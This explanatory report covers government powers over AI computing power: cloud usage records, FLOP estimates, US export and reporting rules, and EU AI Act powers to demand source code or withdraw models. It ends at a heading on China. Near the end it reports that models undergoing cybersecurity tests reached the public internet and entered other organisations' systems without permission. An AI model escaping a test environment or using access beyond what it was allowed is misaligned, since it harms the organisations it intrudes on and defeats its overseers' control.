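# Government authority to monitor or gate the computing power used to train and run AI

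## What computing for AI leaves on record, and what a state could ask for

In AI policy, "compute" means the processing power used to train and run AI systems, and the chips that supply it. Governments have begun to treat it as a point of control. Officials who want to know what an AI company is building can ask the company, but they can also ask the data centre's operator who rents the machines, what ran on them and for how long. A state could go further and require a permit before a computing job starts, or order a running job to stop.

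Regulators are interested in hardware because it is hard to hide. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) points out that training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which nobody can buy or use inconspicuously, while access to data, algorithms and finished models is much harder to restrict. It also warns that control over chips could help an authoritarian government entrench itself.

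### Training and inference

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training is the search for good values for the weights. The program predicts what comes next in a piece of text, compares its prediction with the real text, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A training run is one long job that repeats this cycle over trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The run gives the developer the final weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without paying to train it again.

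Inference means running the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the model predicts an answer one token at a time. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that a training run does, but a popular product has to produce a great many answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024 a higher share went to research and development, but most of that was for experiments, so the final training runs that lawmakers have mostly aimed at used a minority of the company's computing.

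Training works best on chips packed together with very fast links between them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, reports that Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 chips by July 2024. The largest training runs usually last two to four months. Inference spreads more easily over smaller, scattered sites and needs constant internet traffic. It is less clear whether an outsider could reliably tell training from inference by these signs.

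### Who owns the machines

A cluster of that size needs land, electricity and cooling as well as chips, and its owner pays for most of this before running any jobs. Many developers therefore rent. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, though these estimates have wide margins of error. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at that date, up from 63% in early 2024.

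When a developer rents computing power, the provider keeps its own records and can cut off access. A regulator can check the developer's reports against the provider's bills. This check is missing at Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions, which, according to Epoch AI, presumably run mostly on their parent companies' chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the fullest study of what cloud providers could do for regulators, acknowledges that a developer and a provider within the same company have a reason to collude, and suggests whistleblower schemes or direct inspection for such cases. SpaceX now both develops its own models and rents out spare capacity to Anthropic and Google.

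Most AI computing probably does not go to the leading laboratories, according to Epoch AI's estimate of May 2026, so a duty that covered every cloud customer would fall mainly on firms that regulators have no special interest in. Most proposals deal with this by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the duties begin.

### What each layer records

Cloud providers keep a good deal of information, mainly to bill customers correctly, catch fraud and keep their machines working. The table follows the layers that Heim and colleagues distinguish.

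| Layer | Examples | Who has it | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses, login times | Provider, already | Often, with false details |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Provider, already | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Provider, already | Yes, but the job probably runs less efficiently |
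| Chip | How busy each chip is, how fast its memory works | Some providers | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Content | Source code, training data, weights, training settings | Customer | Unclear |

Most regulation starts with the identity layer, which is the weakest. A front company with a working credit card can pass a casual identity check, but it cannot easily disguise a month's use of ten thousand chips on its bill.

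Execution logs, which record what ran on which machines and when, are split between the provider and the customer. The provider's scheduling software tracks which customer has which machines, so it routinely produces a coarse log. A fuller log, with the program's name, its settings and every restart, is normally kept in the customer's own software. How much the provider can see also depends on the contract. Some customers rent "bare metal", a machine without the provider's management software, and the provider then has trouble reading how busy the chips are, although it still runs the network.

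This account is based on published privacy policies and six interviews that Heim and colleagues held with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. That is limited evidence, and no major provider publishes exactly how it meters its customers. But a company that rents out chips by the hour has to count chips and hours, so it seems safe to assume that providers have at least this billing data.

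### What encryption hides

Cloud providers deliberately limit their own access to customer content. They have long encrypted data in storage and in transit, so that only someone with the key can read it. Lu (2025) notes in *Compute Monitoring*, a legal study of the three largest providers, that Google encrypts stored customer content by default and that Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep the keys. A government that orders a provider to hand over encrypted files may therefore receive only data it cannot read.

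Ordinary encryption does not protect data while a job runs, because the processor has to work on readable numbers. Whoever controls the machine could in principle read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running the job in a sealed area of the hardware, called a "trusted execution environment", that even the machine's operator cannot access. The hardware can also issue a signed statement about the code running there, which could let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as that a certain safety test ran, without revealing anything else. Developers have yet to prove that this use works at scale.

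The three big providers offer different things under this name. Amazon builds the protection into its standard design, and AWS, its cloud business, describes it as always on. According to the AWS technical documentation, no employee can log in to the underlying machines or read a customer's memory, and maintenance goes through a short list of logged commands. Microsoft's *Azure offerings* lists confidential machines with an Nvidia H100 chip attached, for customers who want to shut out the cloud operator. Google also sells confidential machines with Nvidia chips, but Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* rules out joining them into clusters and excludes Google's own AI chips, the TPUs. A large training run needs thousands of linked chips, so it cannot currently run under this protection at Google. These are the companies' own descriptions of their products.

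None of it hides usage from the provider, which still assigns the chips, supplies the electricity, carries the traffic and sends the bill, and can do all of this without reading what the customer is computing. Heim and colleagues caution that very detailed measurements could reveal something about the data, but the separation between usage and content is good enough for companies to base their legal practice on it. Microsoft requires a subpoena for non-content data and a warrant for content, according to its *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 190 law-enforcement requests about business customers and had to disclose content in 45 cases and other data in 49. None of the disclosures involved content that a commercial, public-sector or educational customer stored on Azure, its cloud platform. The figures exclude national-security orders,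 which US law lets the company report only in broad ranges.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Usage data is enough for an estimate. Erben and colleagues give the formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is typically 20% to 60% in language-model training, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

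Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second (roughly an H100 working with 16-bit numbers), would deliver 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at an assumed 40% utilisation. They would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to perform 10^25 FLOP, the amount above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and puts extra duties on its developer. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the reporting level in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, would take the same chips about 289 days. With 100,000 chips, it would take about 29 days.

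The provider in this example would have billed for just under seven million chip-hours. It knows the number and type of chips and how long they ran, but has to estimate the utilisation. The estimate matters because the run to 10^25 FLOP takes 58 days at 20% utilisation and only 19 at 60%. An official with only the bill could still calculate an upper limit, because ten thousand chips at full speed for 29 days cannot exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That limit assumes 16-bit numbers, and the same chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. The official also could not tell from the total whether the customer ran one large job or twenty small ones.

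A developer can also estimate training compute from the size of the model and its training data. Training takes about six operations per token for each active weight, so the total is roughly six times the number of active weights times the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a more careful count. This method and the hardware method usually agree to within a factor of two, so each is a fair check on the other. But developers may regard the size of a model and its training data as trade secrets, whereas the hardware method needs little information that the provider does not already have.

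### The possible powers

A state that wanted to use any of this could choose from a range of powers. In rough order of intrusiveness, it could require companies to:

1. Identify customers. Under a know-your-customer rule, a provider verifies and records who is renting, as a bank does with its account holders.
2. Keep records. The provider stores usage data for a fixed period and releases it only on a lawful demand. Most of the data exists already, so the main change is that nobody may delete it.
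3. Report large runs. Above a compute threshold, the developer or the provider informs the state unprompted. A rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed in 2024 would have had providers report certain training runs by foreign customers, with the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, as Lu recounts. For the EU, Erben and colleagues would have developers give notice when they commit the machines, at most two weeks before training begins.
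4. Hand over logs. Officials could then follow the course of a job. The volume is a practical obstacle: in a cluster of 100,000 chips some piece of hardware fails about every half hour, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages in place of a log for every chip.
5. Hand over source code or weights. Here the demand passes from usage data to content, and the state ends up holding a copy of the developer's main asset, which it must then protect from thieves.
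6. Admit inspectors to the data centre or the developer's offices.
7. Obtain prior approval. Work may not start, or a model may not go on sale, until an authority agrees. A provider could enforce this by withholding the chips until the customer shows a permit.
8. Obey shutdown orders. Providers already cut off customers who break their terms, and Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible. To halt one particular model and leave the customer's other work running, a provider would at present have to look at code or data.

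This ranking is debatable in places. A shutdown order need not require a company to disclose anything, and a company might prefer an inspector counting its chips to a demand for its model weights. The burden also depends heavily on how often the state uses a power, since an occasional spot check is less of a burden than continuous monitoring under the same statute.

People disagree about how far along this list a state should go. Some would have cloud providers identify large customers and check what they report. Others would require approval before the work begins. A third group cares most about a power to stop a dangerous system once it is running, and a fourth would give the state no special power over computing.

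## United States rules on who may rent computing power, and the statutes behind them

The US government has mainly used the milder powers on that list, and mostly on foreign customers. Since 2021, presidents have called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers, for developers to report large training runs, and for licences on chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Much of this never took effect or lasted only about a year. Congress has not written a statute for this purpose, so officials have relied on three older ones: the Defense Production Act of 1950, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

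### Identifying foreign customers

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, a cybersecurity measure, on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Foreign hackers were renting servers from American cloud providers, using them to attack American targets, and abandoning the accounts before investigators could catch up. Trump instructed the Department of Commerce to write rules for providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the official term for remotely rented computers. Providers would have to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records on them. Commerce would also gain the power to ban or restrict accounts from particular countries or held by particular foreigners.

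Such an order binds the Commerce Department, but the companies have no new duties until the department issues a final rule. Commerce invited comments in September 2021 and then took more than two years to publish a draft.

The legal basis was IEEPA, the statute behind most American sanctions. To use it, a president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Trump relied on one that President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. IEEPA then allows the president to block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and to demand records and reports about those dealings. This covers a server rented to a foreigner fairly easily, but not one that an American startup rents from an American provider, unless a foreign interest is involved. Even a rule about foreigners puts a small burden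 on domestic customers, because a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking everybody.

### Reports on large training runs

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, brought AI into these rules. A company training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. This applied to clusters with fast internal links that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips working with 16-bit numbers.

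Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that allows a president to steer industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the president obtain information, reports and records from any person, and inspect premises, where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. It expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Because the section does not require an emergency or a foreign party, Biden could use it on American developers working in the United States.

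Under the order, a developer that sent in its report could carry on training without waiting for permission. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun to collect these reports. In September 2024 Commerce proposed requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalised the proposal.

### The cloud rule that Commerce proposed in 2024

Order 14110 also contained an instruction, based on IEEPA, about foreigners who train large models on American cloud services. Commerce combined it with a rulemaking it had begun in 2021 but not finished, and published a proposed rule on 29 January 2024 (89 Fed. Reg. 5698).

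Each provider would have had to run a written customer identification programme, find out who really owned its corporate customers, keep the records for two years after an account closed and certify its compliance every year. It would also have had to hold its foreign resellers to the same standard, because a hacker whom Amazon turns away can try a reseller in another country.

Under a second duty, a provider would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run for a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report was to include the customer's contact and payment details, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of AI chip, and the customer's security practices, including how it protected the model's weights. Unlike most of these details, the information on security practices would have had to come from the customer, and the provider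 would have had to trust the answer. The proposal left the technical definition of such a model to later notices.

Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce did not finish the rule before Biden left office. Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended the reports under the Defense Production Act and removed the basis for the training reports in the cloud rule. He left his own 2021 order, Order 13984, in place, so the rule's identification requirements still have a basis. Commerce appears to have neither finalised nor withdrawn the proposal, and a proposed rule has no legal force. American providers do screen customers against sanctions lists, because IEEPA sanctions forbid them to deal with anyone listed. But almost six years after Order 13984, they seem to have no general federal duty to verify a foreign customer's identity.

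### Whether renting a chip is an export

The other line of policy began with controls on the chips themselves. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. The Export Control Reform Act gives the Commerce Department authority over American items even after they have left the country. The department extends this authority to foreign-made items that depend on American technology, so an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia is still subject to American rules.

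A Chinese company that could not buy the chip could still rent it in Malaysia and use it over the internet. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this as the loophole that the November 2026 rule closes, and names Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, as one suspected seller of such access.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, had itself created this gap in the export rules. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces it to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that the rules do not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. BIS confirmed this in 2014. It also took the view that foreigners could use software on American servers remotely without an export taking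 place, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

The statute's text favours that view. It defines an export as the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, and an item as a commodity, software or technology. When a customer rents a chip, the chip stays where it is. The customer sends in a program and data and gets back results, so the provider seems to be selling a service.

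The argument that the Act covers rentals rests mostly on the purpose of the chip restrictions. The government restricts these chips because of what a buyer can compute with them, and a company that rents ten thousand chips can train the same model as a company that owns them. There is also a textual argument. The Act covers transfers within a foreign country, which it defines as a change in an item's end use or end user, and one could call a company that rents a whole cluster for a year its end user, though it is harder to say that about someone who rents a single chip for an afternoon.

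The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world and added a control on the weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

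In January 2026 a rule in the Federal Register attached conditions to certain chip licences. The buyer must check its customers rigorously enough to keep out unauthorised remote users, and the applicant must list any remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent company has its headquarters there. Later guidance addressed chips bought by Chinese companies outside China. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department said it would enforce the licence requirement for those companies wherever they were, but did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

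### The remote access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule attaches a condition to the chip rather than declaring that renting is an export. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, knowing that it will go into a data centre that gives certain customers a significant amount of computing power. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so sellers cannot protect themselves by not asking.

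These customers are companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a "Group D:5" country, meaning one under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than twenty such countries, including China, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, so it covers a site in Norway or Malaysia that serves a Chinese company's Irish subsidiary. BIS decides on applications case by case.

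The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant": more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. The TPP of a chip is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000:

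12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

Because of the multiplication by bit length, the figure stays the same when the chip doubles its speed by switching to 8-bit numbers.

BIS has set this threshold low enough to cover companies well short of the frontier, as well as companies that only want to run a model for their users. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in three months. They would take more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. Meta used about 22 times as many H100s for Llama 3.1 405B.

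The BIS threshold is based on the capacity that a data centre supplies, whereas the one in Biden's Order 14110 was based on the number of operations in a training run. Somebody has to estimate the operations, but an operator can read the capacity in the contract without knowing what the customer is doing.

The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" undoes part of this advantage. These programs choose which products a shop displays or which videos a social network plays next, and BIS does not regard them as the same kind of threat. To use the exemption, an operator has to know that the chips are doing this and nothing else. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains large language models, so an operator could not tell from the customer's name whether the exemption applied.

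Several provisions are there to stop evasion:

- Data centres that share work over a network as one system count as one. Morrison Foerster expect this to matter to companies with several sites, which may want to keep their Chinese customers' machines separate from the rest.
- The licence requirement can arise after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later takes on a large Chinese one, the owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase.
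- Export rules often let a foreign-made product through if its American content is small. That allowance does not apply here, so putting a covered chip inside a foreign server does not free it.
- Sellers and data centres must look into who owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly.

A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, which would be good enough for inference but clumsy for a single large training run. The ownership test is probably the weaker point, because it depends on where a customer's ultimate parent is, and front companies are set up to hide that.

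Data centres that already supplied such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This threatens their future chip orders but leaves unclear whether their current service is illegal. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also makes claims about the legal status of earlier deployments of this kind, and calls those claims contestable.

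The rule also now requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a raised risk that they will be passed on. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if certain reports are filed. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exporter, re-exporter or transferor files them, so they are mainly a way for Washington to track where chips go. In its summary of the rule, BIS asks data centres to know their customers and who owns them, but does not ask for execution logs or source code.

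The rule also tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export-control category for model weights.

A licence is needed only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country, even though BIS describes the covered data centres as being "wherever located". An American data centre that buys its chips domestically does none of these. The rule therefore appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents a thousand H100s in Texas, though it does cover the same company renting them in Malaysia. The cloud rule proposed in 2024 would at least have required the Texan provider to identify the customer.

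### Supporters and critics

Supporters see the rule as overdue. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, calls it an important step and complains that China had used such gaps for years. The official explanation is more modest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the measure as bringing the treatment of remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is what the administration now calls AI in official documents, under another executive order.)

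According to the same press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. This drew the sharpest early comment. Stan reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations remarked, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The complaint does not show that the policy is wrong, but it has some substance, because the bureau's staff are the people who know how these definitions work in practice, and they will have to answer the operators' questions.

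Objections from industry have so far been about details. Morrison Foerster points out that parts of the rule were unexpected and will affect a wide range of companies, and it advises clients to comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked sites. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Johnson explains that Commerce skipped the usual round of comments beforehand by issuing the rule as "interim final", citing the Export Control Reform Act as its authority.

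### How far the statutes stretch

Two Supreme Court doctrines make it risky to base new powers on old statutes. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must also show that Congress clearly granted it. Control over who may train AI would very likely count as such a power.

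The November rule is vulnerable to both arguments. Suppose the owner of a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips lawfully and now signs a Chinese customer. The chips do not move, and the owner still runs them. To apply the rule, a court would have to find that a change in the end user or end use is itself a "transfer". BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 would help the owner, since the Court in *Loper Bright* still gave some weight to a reading that an agency has held consistently over many years. The owner could also argue that Congress did not reverse those opinions when it passed the 2018 Act. Commerce has a stronger legal position on new shipments, because it has long refused licences based on what a buyer intends to do with an item, and renting it to a Chinese company is one such use.

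But the owner might never get a full hearing on this. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. The exemption covers the provision on which the Court based *Loper Bright*. The owner would probably have to argue that BIS acted entirely outside its statute, which is much harder than showing that another reading is better. Judges are also reluctant to overrule the executive on national security. The rule is therefore probably safer in court than its wording alone suggests.

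The Remote Access Security Act, a bill introduced by the Republican congressman Mike Lawler, would remove most of the doubt by adding remote access to the activities that Commerce may control under the 2018 Act. The House passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The Senate appears not to have passed either. In the meantime, opponents of the government's position can ask why Congress needs to grant a power that Commerce already claims to have. Courts usually give little weight to bills that failed to pass, but the Supreme Court has sometimes counted them against an agency in major questions cases.

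In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court held, 6–3, that IEEPA does not allow a president to impose tariffs. The statute lets the president "regulate" imports, but the majority found that neither that word nor the others around it included a power to tax. Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought the ordinary reading of the text was enough.

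Rules on cloud customers are much easier to defend under IEEPA than the tariffs were. The statute explicitly mentions records and reports, and presidents have always used it to block foreigners' transactions. Commerce could probably finalise the identification half of the 2024 proposal now and defend it in court. A fee on foreign customers' computing would now be hard to justify under IEEPA, as would an attempt to reach domestic training runs by pointing to a developer's foreign investors. A judge might accept that the investors have an "interest" and still doubt that Congress meant to give the president power over the American AI industry on that basis.

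No court ruled on Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. Section 705 is broadly worded, and a survey of who is training large models, and on what machines, looks like the kind of industrial study it mentions. A permanent duty to submit safety-test results is harder to justify under the section, because it serves more to supervise a product than to secure military supplies. The section grants no power to refuse permission. Another part of the Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A lawyer could argue that this extends to control over cloud capacity, but that looks like the kind of overreach the major questions doctrine is meant to prevent. Section 705 is also among the provisions that expire unless Congress renews them every few years.

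### What remains for computing at home

The measures differ most in whose computing they cover. The table shows how they apply to three customers who each want to rent several thousand H100s for a large training run.

| Measure | American developer, chips in Texas | Chinese company, chips in Texas | Chinese company, chips in Malaysia | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports under Order 14110 | Yes, above 10^26 FLOP | Unlikely | Unlikely | Revoked |
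| Proposed cloud rule of 2024 | No | Yes | If the provider is American or its reseller | Apparently still pending |
| Remote access rule of 2026 | No | Apparently not | Yes | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act | No | Yes, if Commerce writes a rule | Yes, if Commerce writes a rule | Passed by the House only |

The only measure with a "yes" in the first column is the one Trump revoked. If OpenAI or Anthropic rents a hundred thousand chips in the United States, none of the measures still in force requires the company or its provider to tell the federal government. A California law requires developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not provide for monitoring their use of computing power.

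A president could change some of this without Congress. A new executive order could bring back the reports under the Defense Production Act within months, and officials would again learn who was training very large models in the United States. But the three statutes offer very little support for an order that made American developers wait for approval, or that stopped a model already running on American machines. A president would almost certainly need Congress to do either.

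## Government access to source code in the EU and China, and the trade agreements that limit it

The European Union and China have both written rules specifically for AI, while the United States relies on older statutes. EU officials can inspect a large model's internals, including its source code, and can take the model off the market. In China, a company must register a chatbot before releasing it to the public. Both systems place duties on the company that makes or offers the model and mostly do not regulate the data centre. Several trade agreements forbid governments from demanding source code from foreign companies, but the exceptions vary considerably.

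### Which models the EU can examine

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Any company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market (a "provider") must document it. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong in this group. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or impact, and it can change the threshold.

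A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers book their machines well in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends. The provider does not have to wait for an answer. It must document the computing power and time that training took, and the Commission can ask to see this documentation. The Commission can therefore learn roughly what American officials learned under Biden's Order 14110, but the Act gives it no routine access to a cloud provider's bills to check the figure.

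### From documents to source code

Article 91 allows the Commission, through its AI Office, to ask a provider for this documentation and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the foundation of the whole system, because the Office cannot judge a provider's conduct without reliable information about the model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer.

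The stronger power is in the European Commission's *Article 92*. The AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of member-state representatives. The Commission can then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is the interface through which outside software sends a model questions and receives its answers.)

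In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified that those "means and tools" could include source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Officials may ask for every level of access the company gives its employees, and may inspect and alter the model's internal state while it runs. They can also require the company to switch off any logging that would let it monitor their work.

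On paper, this is deeper access than any American measure has so far provided for. The decision must specify what access the Commission wants and by when, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. Outside experts must declare their interests and protect the company's secrets. The regulation does not mention cloud providers' usage records, although access to the hosting infrastructure would presumably reveal some of them. It is unclear how much officials could learn about a model's abilities from its source code.

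### Taking a model off the market

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses such a request. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

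Article 93 mainly gives the Commission power over sales. It does not expressly allow the Commission to halt a training run or to stop a company from using an unreleased model internally. The Commission could try to order either as a "mitigation measure", which the article does not define, but only after an evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern".

The July regulation adds a power closer to a gate. In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence on its face points to a breach of the Act. A provider could reasonably argue that the Act doesn't authorize this power. The Act required the Commission to set the details of evaluations and the procedural safeguards for fines, and a ban on releasing a product is hard to fit under either.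 The Commission would presumably answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that an interim measure only does so sooner.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Days earlier, the EU had amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI". *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, dates the regulation to 24 July. The amendments did not delay enforcement against general-purpose models. The Commission's consolidated text marks every change and shows none in Articles 51, 92 or 93.

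The EU has delayed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Most of those rules now start on 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Under Article 74, they can read a system's source code only after making a reasoned request. They must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and must have already exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Those requirements do not apply yet, so the authorities can have little use for this power before December 2027. Access to the code of a program that sorts CVs is in this respect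 more restricted than access to a frontier model's code, because Article 92 does not require officials to try other methods first when the concern is systemic risk.

The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most applications, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model. For these, ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* shows that the Office may enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and order a company to retain data. The Office must get a judge's authorisation where national law requires it. It can also read source code under the same conditions as a national authority. The power to enter covers only premises in the EU, so inspectors could not use it at a data centre in Texas.

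### How the Commission has used its powers

According to European Commission guidance, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the small Spanish website TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than thirty, but the figure needs better support.

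The Office titled these letters "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but must not give a misleading answer, and the new Article 75a uses the term the same way. It is unclear whether the Office meant answering these letters to be optional, since the Act provides for fines on providers that ignore a request under Article 91.

A harder case followed in October, when the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information (Yicai, *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查*, 2026). The companies had disclosed over the summer that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had reached the public internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. By 6 December the Commission was assessing their replies and could open formal investigations within the month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies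 as probes loom* (2026).

The Act may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of models that escape from a testing environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the companies could argue that their tests fall under this exclusion. The Commission could reply that the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and that a provider's duty to manage systemic risk covers a model's whole life. The companies would also find it much harder to invoke the exclusion for any model that was already on sale when it escaped.

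There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 92 to obtain anyone's source code, or Article 93 to restrict a model.

### Registration in China

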